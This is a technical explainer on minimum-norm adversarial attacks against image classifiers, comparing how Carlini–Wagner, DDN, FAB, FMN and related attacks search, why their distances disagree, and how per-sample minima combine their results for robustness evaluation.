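# Disagreement among minimum-norm adversarial attacks, and combining their results example by example

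## What does a minimum-norm attack measure?

A minimum-norm adversarial attack is an algorithm that searches for the smallest change to an input that makes a trained classifier misclassify it. Researchers use the size of that change to measure robustness. The larger the change needed, the more robust the model is considered. Most of this work concerns image classifiers and usually assumes that the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights.

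An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers from 0 (off) to 1 (full intensity), with one number per pixel in greyscale and three in colour. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 784 numbers, and a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset has 3,072. The network turns these into one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Software can also compute the gradient of a chosen output, which gives how fast that output rises or falls as each pixel value increases. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, while an attack uses them to adjust the image and leaves the weights unchanged.

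In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found hardly visible changes that altered the prediction for every sample they tried, and called the altered images "adversarial examples". Random noise is far less effective. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them were still classified correctly. Distortions of about 0.06 found by a search reduced accuracy to zero.

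### The size of a change

The perturbation δ that an attack adds to an image is a list of numbers as long as the image. Researchers measure its size as a single number in four ways. The table applies them to two perturbations of an imaginary four-pixel image.

| Norm | What it measures | δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | δ = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many values change | 2 | 4 |
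| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| ℓ2 | ordinary straight-line distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The two changes are equally large under ℓ2, but the first is smaller under ℓ0 and ℓ1 and the second is smaller under ℓ∞, so "the smallest change" depends on the choice of norm. (ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, but it is usually called one.) Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that none of these distances matches human perception perfectly. Under ℓ0, they count a colour pixel once if any of its three values changes, while other work counts each value separately, so the measured size of the same perturbation can differ threefold.

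The norms constrain one another. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) states that, for a perturbation of an image with d values, the ℓ∞ size is never more than the ℓ2 size, which is never more than the ℓ1 size, which is at most √d times the ℓ2 size. In high dimensions, these sizes can still differ greatly. For example, shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or eight steps of the usual 256-level pixel scale, has an ℓ∞ size of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.74.

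### The minimisation problem

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, state the problem in its usual modern form. For an image x with true label y,

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to: the highest logit at x + δ belongs to some class other than y, and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

The second condition, the box constraint, keeps the result a valid image. The size of the smallest δ that meets the conditions is the minimal adversarial distance of that input. The result can be classified as any wrong class, although an attack may aim for one chosen wrong class (a targeted run) to guide the search.

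The first condition either holds or fails, so it has no useful gradient for an attack to follow. Attacks therefore use a smooth substitute. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, use the margin, which is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the other classes. If an image of a "3" gets a logit of 4.0 for "3" and the next highest logit is 3.1 for "8", the margin is 0.9, and the model errs once the margin falls below zero. An image that the model already gets wrong has a negative margin before any perturbation, so the solution is δ = 0.

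For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary can be computed without a search. Göpfert and colleagues give a closed formula that divides the absolute score by a norm of the weights: the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 distance, the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ distance, and the ℓ∞ norm for ℓ1 distance. With two pixels, weights (3, 4) and a score of 1, the distance is 1/5 in ℓ2, 1/7 in ℓ∞ and 1/4 in ℓ1, as long as a nearest boundary point satisfies the box constraint.

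With a neural network, the boundary is curved and the problem is no longer convex. In a convex problem, every downhill path ends at the same lowest value. Here, the misclassified images can form separate regions, each with its own nearest point. Take a single pixel with value 0.5, and suppose the model errs below 0.38 and above 0.60. The true distance is 0.10, upwards. But if the margin at 0.5 decreases as the pixel value falls, an attack that follows the gradient lowers the value, stops at 0.38 and returns 0.12. Nothing at 0.38 shows that there is a closer error in the other direction. Szegedy and colleagues noted this limitation in their own method, which would be exact for a convex loss but is only approximate for neural networks.

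Better engineering won't remove the difficulty altogether. Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network (one built from sums, multiplications by constants and the function max(0, t)) has an adversarial example within a given distance. No known algorithm solves every case of this problem in a time that grows manageably with the size of the network. This is a worst-case result, and a particular network may be much easier.

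### Why the answer is an upper bound

When a minimum-norm attack succeeds, the distance it returns is an upper bound on the minimal adversarial distance. Suppose it returns a misclassified image at distance 0.5. Running the model once on that image confirms the misclassification, so the minimal distance is at most 0.5. It could be smaller, because the attack may have ended in a misclassified region that isn't the nearest one. An attack that finds no adversarial example gives no bound, as Marro and Lombardi note.

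A lower bound requires a proof, which a verifier can provide. A verifier is a program that either proves that no error exists within a given radius or produces one. Calling it repeatedly narrows down the true distance, with each call halving the interval between the largest radius proven safe and the smallest radius with a known error. The obstacle is the amount of computation this takes. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) speeds up such sequences of calls by up to 1.9 times by reusing what earlier calls ruled out, but the underlying problem is still NP-complete.

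On very small networks, researchers have computed the true minimum distance and measured how loose the attacks' upper bounds are. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, took an MNIST network with about 20,000 weights and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack from ten images towards each of the nine wrong labels. Under ℓ∞, the verifier finished on 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the attack's average distance was 0.042 against a proven minimum of 0.038, and the average improvement was 11.6%, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result. As described above, the cause was gradient descent settling in a local minimum. Random steps before the descent did not help much. A small step towards the true solution did, but taking one requires already knowing where that solution is.

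Marro and Lombardi repeated the comparison on a larger scale, using roughly 2,250 images from each of two datasets. For each image they took the closest result from seven attacks, one of which was random noise. Under ℓ∞, the distances were on average 4.1% too large on MNIST and 2.2% too large on CIFAR-10. These results are only partly reassuring, because the networks had at most about 80,000 parameters and the comparison left out the 12% to 16% of examples on which the exact solver had not proved its solution optimal. Nobody has the true distances for networks of practical size.

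### Fixed-budget attacks

In the other large family of attacks, the analyst sets a perturbation size ε in advance, called the budget, and the attack pushes the model as far towards a wrong answer as it can without exceeding ε. This problem is easier to handle because the yes-or-no condition is no longer a constraint, and the remaining limit is simple to enforce. Under ℓ∞, for example, the attack clips every change to lie between −ε and ε. But the result applies to only one budget. The size of the perturbation is also not very informative, because a larger change usually produces a more confident error, so the attack tends to use the whole budget.

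A fixed-budget attack can be used to find a distance by searching over budgets. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 102 attack implementations, starts with a budget of 100 for ℓ0, 10 for ℓ1, 1 for ℓ2 or 1/255 for ℓ∞. It doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one budget that fails and a larger one that succeeds. It then bisects between them, with a limit of ten runs for the whole search.

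Suppose an ℓ∞ attack succeeds on an image only at perturbation sizes of 5.3/255 or more. In units of 1/255, it fails at 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds at 8. Bisection then tries 6 (success), 5 (failure), 5.5 (success), 5.25 (failure), 5.375 (success) and 5.3125 (success). After these ten runs, the returned distance is at most 5.3125/255.

This search resembles the verifier's bisection, but the lower end of its interval is not proven to be free of errors. The failure at 5/255 shows only that this attack found no error within that radius. If an error exists at 4.8/255 and the attack missed it, the search never goes back below 5/255.

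The runs must also share a fixed amount of computation, usually measured in queries. A query is one forward pass through the model, from image to logits, or one backward pass, which yields the gradient. A typical gradient step needs both, so it uses two queries. Cinà and colleagues allow 2,000 queries per image. A minimum-norm attack can use them for about 1,000 steps in a single run, while a fixed-budget attack under this search gets about 100 steps in each of its ten runs.

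### From single distances to a robustness curve

There are several ways to summarize the distances an attack finds across many test images. The success rate is the share of inputs for which the attack returns any misclassified point, however far from the original. (Many papers use the same term for the share of inputs misclassified within a fixed distance budget.) With no limit on distance, the success rate should be 100%, because the attack could in principle replace the image with one of something else, so a lower rate suggests a problem with the attack.

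*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* used the mean distance as early as 2015, defining a classifier's robustness as the average norm of the minimal perturbations that change its predictions. The median distance is the perturbation budget at which the attack succeeds on half of the inputs.

The robustness curve keeps more of the information. For each budget ε, it gives the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly, measured in practice as the share whose returned distance exceeds ε. (Göpfert and colleagues plot the share misclassified instead.) The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and falls as ε grows. Because every returned distance is an upper bound, the measured curve is never below the true one.

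Running a minimum-norm attack once per image gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget, as Pintor and colleagues stress, whereas a fixed-budget attack gives one point. The whole curve matters because different models' curves can cross, which changes their ranking. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under ℓ2 attack at a range of budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places as the budget changed.

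The curve and the mean are closely related. Take five images with returned distances 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, where the zero belongs to an image that the model got wrong from the start. The mean is 0.4. The curve stands at 0.8 until ε = 0.2, at 0.6 until 0.3, at 0.4 until 0.5, at 0.2 until 1.0, and at zero after that. Its area is 0.16 + 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.10, again 0.4. This holds in general. An image with distance d adds one share to the height of the curve from 0 up to d and nothing beyond, so it contributes d divided by the number of images to the area, and the sum of those contributions is the mean:

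mean distance = ∫ ρ(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ∞, where ρ(ε) is the height of the curve.

The mean equals the area under the curve only if inputs that are already wrong count as zero and the attack succeeds on every input. Leaving out the inputs that are already wrong raises the mean in the example to 0.5 but doesn't change the curve. If the attack fails on the fifth image, the curve never falls below 0.2 and the full area is infinite, though the median stays at 0.3. Averaging only the four successes would give 0.25, which makes the attack look stronger for having failed. Stopping the area at some largest budget keeps it finite, but counts a failure as if the attack had succeeded exactly at that budget.

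All these summaries are only as accurate as the distances used to compute them. Suppose two attacks run on the same photograph under ℓ2, and one returns 0.50 and the other 0.62. Both are valid upper bounds on the minimal adversarial distance, but the larger one overstates the model's robustness. Someone who ran only the second attack would count the model as correct on this photograph at a budget of 0.55, even though the first attack found an error within that budget. Even with both results, we can't tell how far 0.50 is above the minimal adversarial distance. On the next photograph, the second attack may return the smaller distance.

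## How do the main attacks search, and why do they stop at different points?

The attacks in this section start from the same minimisation problem and follow gradients. They differ in how they reconcile two conflicting aims: making the model err, which is easier with a large change, and keeping the change small. Pintor and colleagues sort gradient-based minimum-norm attacks into three groups. Soft-constraint attacks, such as Carlini–Wagner, use a term for each aim and minimise the sum. Boundary attacks, such as FAB, move along the surface where the prediction changes. Projected-gradient attacks, such as DDN and FMN, limit the perturbation to a radius that they adjust at every step.

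### Carlini–Wagner

The ℓ2 attack of Carlini and Wagner replaces the misclassification constraint with a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(m(x + δ), 0)

Here m is the margin. Once the model errs, the penalty is zero and only the size of the change matters. The positive weight c sets how strongly the attack penalizes a remaining margin relative to a larger change. In the original version, the attacker chooses a wrong class t, and m is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t.

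The attack has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop keeps c fixed and runs the Adam optimiser for up to 10,000 steps. Adam is a form of gradient descent that uses running averages of past gradients to adapt the step for each coordinate. Plain gradient descent gave Carlini and Wagner equally good results, but more slowly. The outer loop is a binary search over c, which raises c if the last run found no error and lowers it if the run found one.

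To satisfy the box constraint, the attack writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises w. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a pixel value between 0 and 1. This avoids two problems with the simpler method of clipping the pixels. Clipping after each step disturbs optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps. Clipping inside the objective can leave a pixel far beyond its limit, where the gradient is zero and so can't move it back.

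The result depends heavily on c. If c is too small, the loss is lower near the original than across the boundary, and the run ends without finding a misclassification. If c is too large, the first steps reduce only the margin, not the distance, so they lead toward whichever misclassification is easiest to reach. In Carlini and Wagner's test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but the distances were larger.

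No single value of c suits every image. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, ran the attack on MNIST and found best values of c from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a 65,536-fold range. Searching that range takes many gradient computations, about 54,000 when the attack tried nine values of c per image.

The other design choice is the penalty term. Szegedy and colleagues had used a similar sum with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, as the penalty. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability of the class in question. Each class's probability is e to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of these powers over all classes. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalty terms on MNIST, and a cross-entropy penalty gave mean distances 25% to 30% larger than the margin did.

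They traced the problem to the gradient of the cross-entropy, which is very small when the model is very confident. Its average was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so a weight large enough to start the search is about half a million times too large once the search nears the boundary.

### DDN

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues designed their attack, DDN (decoupled direction and norm), to avoid the search over c. It has no penalty for size. Instead it fixes the length of the perturbation at each step and uses the gradient only to choose a direction. Starting from δ = 0 and a radius ε = 1, each step does the following:

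1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at the current image, rescale it to length α, and add it to δ.
2. If the model misclassifies the current image, shrink the radius to (1 − γ)ε. Otherwise, grow it to (1 + γ)ε.
3. Rescale δ to length ε, add it to the original image, and clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1.

The attack returns the closest misclassified image it found. Rescaling the gradient in the first step makes tiny and huge gradients produce steps of equal length, which removes the difficulty that Carlini and Wagner had found with cross-entropy. The step length α falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run, while γ stays at 0.05.

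The value of γ follows from the number of steps. After 100 reductions of 5%, a radius of 1 has shrunk to about 0.006, or one and a half levels of a single pixel on the 256-level scale. DDN rounds the image to that scale at every step, so a smaller radius would serve no purpose. Near the boundary, the radius alternates between growing and shrinking. Each pair of steps multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, a reduction of a quarter of a percent, so the search is finer than γ alone would suggest.

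### FAB

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, built FAB on the exact distance formula for linear classifiers. At each step FAB treats the network as linear around the current image. For each wrong class l, it estimates the distance to the boundary as

(true logit − logit of l) / ‖gradient of that difference‖

and heads for the class with the smallest estimate. The norm in the denominator, called the dual norm, is the same as in the linear formula.

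The estimated boundary with the selected class is a flat surface, a hyperplane. FAB finds the nearest point on it to the current image, and also the nearest point on it to the original image, both within the box. It then takes a weighted average of these two points. The weight on the original's point is

a = d / (d + d₀), but at most 0.1,

where d and d₀ are the distances of the current image and the original from the hyperplane. This bias stops the search from drifting away from the original. The limit on a matters because the linear approximation holds only near the current image, and the original may lie well outside that neighbourhood. FAB also overshoots slightly, by 5% in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, to make sure that it crosses the true boundary.

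When the new point is misclassified, FAB records it, steps back to 0.9 times the new point plus 0.1 times the original, and searches from there for a boundary crossing closer to the original. After the last iteration, it moves the best result closer to the boundary with three interpolation steps on the line between that result and the original. DeepFool, an older attack, also projects onto linearised boundaries, but it has no bias towards the original and stops at the first misclassified point.

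FAB has no step size to tune, but it computes a gradient for every class, which is impractical on a dataset such as ImageNet with 1,000 classes. For such cases, Croce and Hein provide a version that targets one wrong class per run and projects only onto the boundary with that class.

### FMN

Pintor and colleagues' FMN (fast minimum-norm) combines DDN's adjustable radius with a linear estimate like FAB's. It works under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Until FMN finds its first error, it sets the radius to

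ε = ‖δ‖ + m / ‖∇m‖,

which is the size of the current perturbation plus the estimated distance still to go, again with the dual norm in the denominator. Take the "3" from the previous section, with a margin of 0.9, and suppose that the gradient has norm 3. The first radius is 0.3. If the margin at that distance turns out to be 0.2, with a gradient norm of 2, the next radius is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

After the first misclassification, FMN switches to multiplying the radius, by (1 − γ) when the current image is misclassified and by (1 + γ) when it isn't. Unlike DDN's γ, FMN's decays during the run, from 0.05 or 0.3 to 0.0001 in the published experiments, so the oscillation around the boundary dies down. A shrinking step also never leaves the radius above the best distance found so far.

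FMN updates the perturbation δ by taking a step of decaying length against the gradient of the margin and then projecting the result. The projection shortens δ only if it exceeds the current radius ε, whereas DDN always rescales δ to exactly that radius. FMN does not do this because forcing every perturbation to full length hinders the search under norms that favour few changes. Under ℓ0, the projection keeps the ε largest changes and sets the others to zero.

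FMN can also start from an image of another class. It then runs a ten-step binary search along the line between that image and the original to find a point near the boundary, and continues its normal search from there.

### ALMA, PDPGD, APGD and sigma-zero

*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) introduces ALMA, which still uses a penalty but adapts its weight at every step of a single run. The weight rises while the model classifies the example correctly and falls when it makes an error. Raw updates made the weight spike, so ALMA smooths them with a moving average. On one MNIST digit, this reduced the final ℓ2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. The learning rate stays constant until the first error, then decays to a hundredth of its initial value. ALMA can use any distance that has a gradient, including measures of perceived colour difference.

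Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, describe the search as a game between two players. One changes the perturbation to reduce a weighted sum of its size and a loss. The other increases the weight on the loss when the model is right and reduces it when the model is wrong. Their PDGD attack uses ordinary gradient steps for both players. PDPGD handles norms without a usable gradient by taking a gradient step on the loss alone and then applying a proximal operator, which shrinks the perturbation. For example, the changes (0.30, −0.05, 0.12) become (0.20, 0, 0.02) for ℓ1 with a shrinkage of 0.1, and (0.30, 0, 0.12) for ℓ0 with a threshold of 0.1.

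*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced APGD, a fixed-budget attack. APGD is a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that sets its step size automatically. PGD alternates gradient steps with projections back into the budget. APGD's first step size is twice the budget. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far. Rony, Granger and colleagues ran APGD inside a binary search over budgets to get a distance from it.

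Sigma-zero, published in 2024, works only under ℓ0, which counts the changed values. That count has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces it with the sum of δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ) over all values. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.1 counts as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. Each step reduces this sum together with the margin, then sets every change smaller in size than a threshold to zero. The threshold rises after a success, which removes more changes, and falls after a failure.

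### Why the attacks reach different classes

In the appendix to the FMN paper, Pintor and colleagues show attacks on a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship, against a network trained to resist adversarial examples. Most of the attacks change the prediction to "airplane", but FMN changes it to "dog" at a much smaller distance. They note that attacks might sometimes return different distances because they reach different classes.

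To see how this can happen, suppose that only two pixels matter, and let u and v be the changes to them. The margin of the true class over class A is 1.0 − u, and its margin over class B is 1.2 − 2v. Distances are ℓ2, the box constraint has no effect, and a margin of zero counts as an error. The model misclassifies the input once u reaches 1.0 or v reaches 0.6, so the minimal adversarial distance is 0.6.

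An attack that descends on the smallest margin starts in the wrong direction. At u = v = 0, class A has the smaller margin, 1.0 against 1.2, and that margin depends only on u. Each step therefore raises u and leaves v at zero, which widens the gap between the two margins. At u = 0.5 they are 0.5 and 1.2. The search ends at (1.0, 0) and returns a distance of 1.0, which is two thirds larger than the true minimum.

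This point is a local minimum, so better fine-tuning around it would not help. Any point less than 0.6 away from (1.0, 0) has v below 0.6, so the model cannot classify it as B. An error there requires u to be at least 1.0, so its distance from the original, √(u² + v²), is also at least 1.0. To find a closer error, the search would have to pass through a region where the model is correct.

FAB divides each margin by the norm of its gradient. This gives 1.0/1 = 1.0 for A and 1.2/2 = 0.6 for B, so FAB moves toward B. With the 5% overshoot, its first step lands at v = 0.63, which is misclassified. The backward step returns to 0.567, the next step reaches 0.603, and the final interpolation gives 0.6.

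Even the Carlini–Wagner attack's search over c does not help here. With c = 1, the untargeted version minimises u² + (1.0 − u) along its path and stops at u = 0.5, where the model is still correct. The total there is 0.75, compared with 0.36 at (0, 0.6), but descent from the original never reaches that lower point. After the failed run, the outer loop raises c, on the assumption that it was too small, until the inner loop reaches u = 1.0 at c = 2.

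The table gives the point at which each search settles if it follows its update rules to convergence.

| Search | Final point (u, v) | Returned distance |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, untargeted | (1.0, 0) | 1.0 |
| FMN, started from the original | (1.0, 0) | 1.0 |
| DDN | (0.13, 0.6) | 0.61 |
| DDN, all logits multiplied by 10 | (1.0, 0) | 1.0 |
| FAB | (0, 0.6) | 0.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner, targeted at B | (0, 0.6) | 0.6 |

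FMN does badly here, although it found the closer class for the ship. FAB's rule can also fail, because it relies on a margin continuing to fall at its present rate. If B's margin levelled off at 0.2, the nearest error would be in class A, and FAB's first step towards B would be wasted.

### Targeted runs and restarts

A run targeted at B solves the example immediately, because A's margin no longer influences the direction. But nobody knows beforehand which class is nearest, so the analyst has to try several. Carlini and Wagner call an untargeted attack a more efficient but often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class and keeping the closest result. Attacking every wrong class takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 and would take 999 on ImageNet. A compromise that needs fewer runs is to target only the classes with the highest logits. Croce and Hein report that this version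 of FAB almost always did better than ordinary FAB on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but that ordinary FAB was almost always better on MNIST.

A restart changes the starting point instead. Carlini and Wagner suggest drawing new starting points at random from a ball around the original, with radius equal to the best distance found so far. In the example, this ball is a disc of radius 1.0, and class B has the smaller margin in about 44% of it. Descent on the margin from any point in that 44% leads to B, so five restarts would all miss B about 5% of the time.

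This method looks more effective in two dimensions than it would in many, however. Suppose the image has 3,072 values, but still only two of them matter. FAB draws its restarts at half the best distance, which is 0.5 here, and a random perturbation of that size typically changes each value by about 0.009. For B to have the smaller margin, 2v − u must exceed 0.2, which is about ten standard deviations away, so restarts of this kind would practically never find class B.

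Larger starting perturbations reach farther from the original input. Matyasko and Chau start from uniform noise of up to 0.25 per value on CIFAR-10. With that noise, B would have the smaller margin 30% of the time in the example, but the search would begin at an ℓ2 distance of about 8 and would then have to move back toward the input.

These figures apply to a model whose gradients are the same everywhere. In a real network the gradients vary with the input, so a small random start can alter the path more. Random steps helped little on the small MNIST network of Carlini, Katz and colleagues, but Croce and Hein found restarts useful, especially against models trained for robustness. For ℓ1 attacks, raising the number of restarts from 10 to 100 reduced the average accuracy under FAB from 33.3% to 29.5% across their MNIST and CIFAR-10 models.

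### The loss and the scale of the logits

DDN escapes the local minimum in the example because it uses cross-entropy. The gradient of this loss sums over all wrong classes, weighting each by its probability. At the start, A is slightly more probable than B, but B's logit responds twice as strongly to a change in its pixel. The combined gradient therefore points mostly towards B, but its small component towards A makes DDN settle at 0.61 instead of 0.6.

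Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves every prediction and every true distance unchanged. But the margins at the start become 10 and 12, and B's probability falls from 82% of A's to 14%. The gradient now points mostly towards A, and DDN returns 1.0. FAB gives the same answer as before, because the factor of 10 appears in both the margin and its gradient and cancels out. Croce and Hein proved that this holds for FAB in general.

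Large logits can also stop a search completely. If the model assigns the true class a probability extremely close to 1, the computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero. In the FAB paper, Croce and Hein give an example from a published CIFAR-10 defence, tested under ℓ∞ at a budget of 8/255. PGD on the cross-entropy left accuracy at 90.2%. After they divided the logits by a million, the same attack reduced accuracy to 12.9%, and to 2.5% with a larger step size. FAB reduced it to 0.3% on the original network.

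The margin is safer than cross-entropy, but its value still grows with the logits. APGD also offers the difference of logits ratio, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so any common factor in the logits cancels. ALMA uses a slightly modified version of this ratio as its constraint.

### Step schedules

Even with the same loss and starting point, attacks can differ from the first step. DDN always starts with a radius of 1.05. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, where its median result was 0.13, this puts the first point about eight times too far out, and the radius needs some 40 reductions to come down. The gradients that set the direction early in the run therefore come from well beyond the nearest boundary. FMN makes its first estimate from the gradient at the original image, so its early steps depend on the loss near that image. This is a disadvantage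 where the loss there is flat or noisy, and Pintor and colleagues suggest that this is why FMN sometimes did slightly worse than other attacks on robust models.

DDN and FMN spread the decay of their step sizes over the whole run, so changing the number of steps changes the path from the beginning. Rony, Granger and colleagues saw an effect of this kind with FMN under ℓ1 on ImageNet. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 lowered the median distance from 8.43 to 7.58, but it also lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 93.9%, so for some images the shorter run found an error that the longer one missed.

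These design choices also interact. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) split well-known attacks into interchangeable parts, including the loss, the optimiser, the random restart and the tanh substitution. They recombined these into 576 attacks, 568 of them new, and tested them on seven datasets. Whether a part helped depended on the data, the norm, the other parts of the attack, and whether the model had been trained for robustness.

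## How are the results of several attacks combined example by example?

To combine several attacks, an analyst runs all of them on the same images and keeps, for each image, the smallest distance that any of them returned. This is the per-sample minimum. If attack a returns the distance d_a(x) for image x, then

d*(x) = the smallest d_a(x) over all attacks a in the pool.

An attack that finds no error on an image is assigned an infinite distance, so it doesn't affect the combined result if another attack succeeded on that image. Scionis and colleagues call the combined result the attack frontier. Cinà and colleagues treat it as the output of an imaginary best attack, and AttackBench scores the real attacks against it. Several runs of one algorithm, such as nine targeted runs or ten restarts, can be combined in the same way by keeping the closest result for each image.

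Take four images that the model classifies correctly, and two attacks:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.700 |
| Attack B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.625 |
| Per-sample minimum | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.475 |

Each attack finds the closer adversarial example on two of the four images. B has the smaller mean distance, 0.625, which is what a study would report if it used only the better attack. On images 1 and 3, A's adversarial examples are closer than B's by 0.4 and 0.2, so taking the smaller distance for each image lowers the mean by 0.6/4 = 0.15, to 0.475.

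The effect on accuracy at a given budget can be larger. At a budget of 0.5, images 2 and 4 survive attack A, so accuracy is 50%. Images 1, 3 and 4 survive B, which gives 75%. Only image 4 survives both, so the combined accuracy is 25%.

### What the minimum guarantees

The per-sample minimum is still an upper bound on the minimal adversarial distance, because it is one of the distances the attacks returned, and each of those is an upper bound.

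The distance an attack returns may be larger than the true minimum but never smaller, so picking the smallest of several results for an example only removes error. The same choice would be suspect with noisy measurements, which can err in either direction. The lowest of ten thermometer readings, for example, is probably too low.

This argument assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) required this of every model entered in their competition. With a randomised defence, a misclassification may be due to chance, and adding attacks to the pool makes such a chance error more likely. When Croce and Hein tested randomised defences, they ran each attack five times and, for each image, used the attack that did better on average. They consider FAB unsuitable for these models because it returns points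 on or very near the decision boundary, where a small random variation can undo the error. Other minimum-norm attacks also aim for the boundary, so the same problem should affect them.

The distances also have to be correct, because taking the minimum can select a distance that is wrongly small, whereas an average would dilute the error. If a software fault made B report 0.05 for image 4, the combined result would be 0.05, no matter how much larger A's distance was. AttackBench guards against this by saving the best adversarial image found during a run and measuring its distance from the original, rather than relying on the distance the attack reports.

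Adding an attack to the pool can never raise the minimum distance found for an image, because the earlier results stay in the pool. The mean and median of these per-sample minimums, and every point on the combined robustness curve, can therefore only fall or stay the same.

Averaging over attacks has no such guarantee. The average of A's and B's means is 0.66. Adding a poor attack that returns 2.0 on every image would raise it to 1.11, making the model look more robust. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues repeat this criticism of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark that reported average rather than worst-case results over several attacks.

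More computation also can't raise the minimum if the analyst keeps the earlier results. Scionis and colleagues record distances every 10 queries during a run, so a smaller query limit corresponds to an earlier point in the same run. Replacing a short run with a longer one can raise the minimum, because the longer run can miss errors that the shorter one found, as happened with FMN on ImageNet.

Scionis and colleagues use this property to reject weak defences early. They attacked one CIFAR-10 defence under ℓ∞ with 12,000 queries per image and a second with 4,000. The second defence's curve was already below the first's at every perturbation size, and more queries could only lower it, so they rejected the second defence without running the remaining 8,000. This is a sound way to compare a candidate with an established result, but it doesn't prove that the first defence is more robust, because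 a better attack might still lower the first curve below the second.

The per-sample minimum also doesn't show how far below it the true distance lies. On image 3, the attacks returned 0.5 and 0.7, and the true distance could be 0.49 or 0.05. Attacks can also agree on a distance that is too large. In the two-pixel example of the previous section, FMN and the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack both end at 1.0, although the true distance is 0.6. Adding FAB to these two would lower the minimum to 0.6, but adding more attacks that follow the smallest margin from the same starting point would not.

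### Why whole curves are not enough

Sheatsley and colleagues combined their 576 attacks differently, in what they call the Pareto Ensemble Attack. For each budget, it takes the one attack whose whole set of adversarial examples leaves the model with the lowest accuracy. On a plot, this is the lower envelope of the attacks' accuracy curves. No single attack gave the lowest accuracy at every budget.

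The table compares this envelope with the per-sample minimum on the four images. Each range includes its lower end but not its upper end. Below 0.2, all four columns are at 100%.

| Budget | Attack A | Attack B | Lower envelope | Per-sample minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 75% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
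| 0.7 to 0.8 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a budget of 0.5, the envelope stays at 50%, which is A's result, while the per-sample minimum gives 25%. The per-sample curve is never above the envelope, because an image that survives the combination must survive every attack. The area under the envelope is 0.55, compared with 0.475 for the per-sample minimum.

The gap between the two depends on whether the same images are hard for both attacks. Suppose A had returned the same four distances in a different order: 0.5, 0.2, 0.9, 1.2. Both attacks would then rank the images identically, from image 2 as the easiest to image 4 as the hardest. A's mean and curve would not change, but the per-sample minimum would be 0.5, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. Its mean would be 0.55, which equals the area under the envelope.

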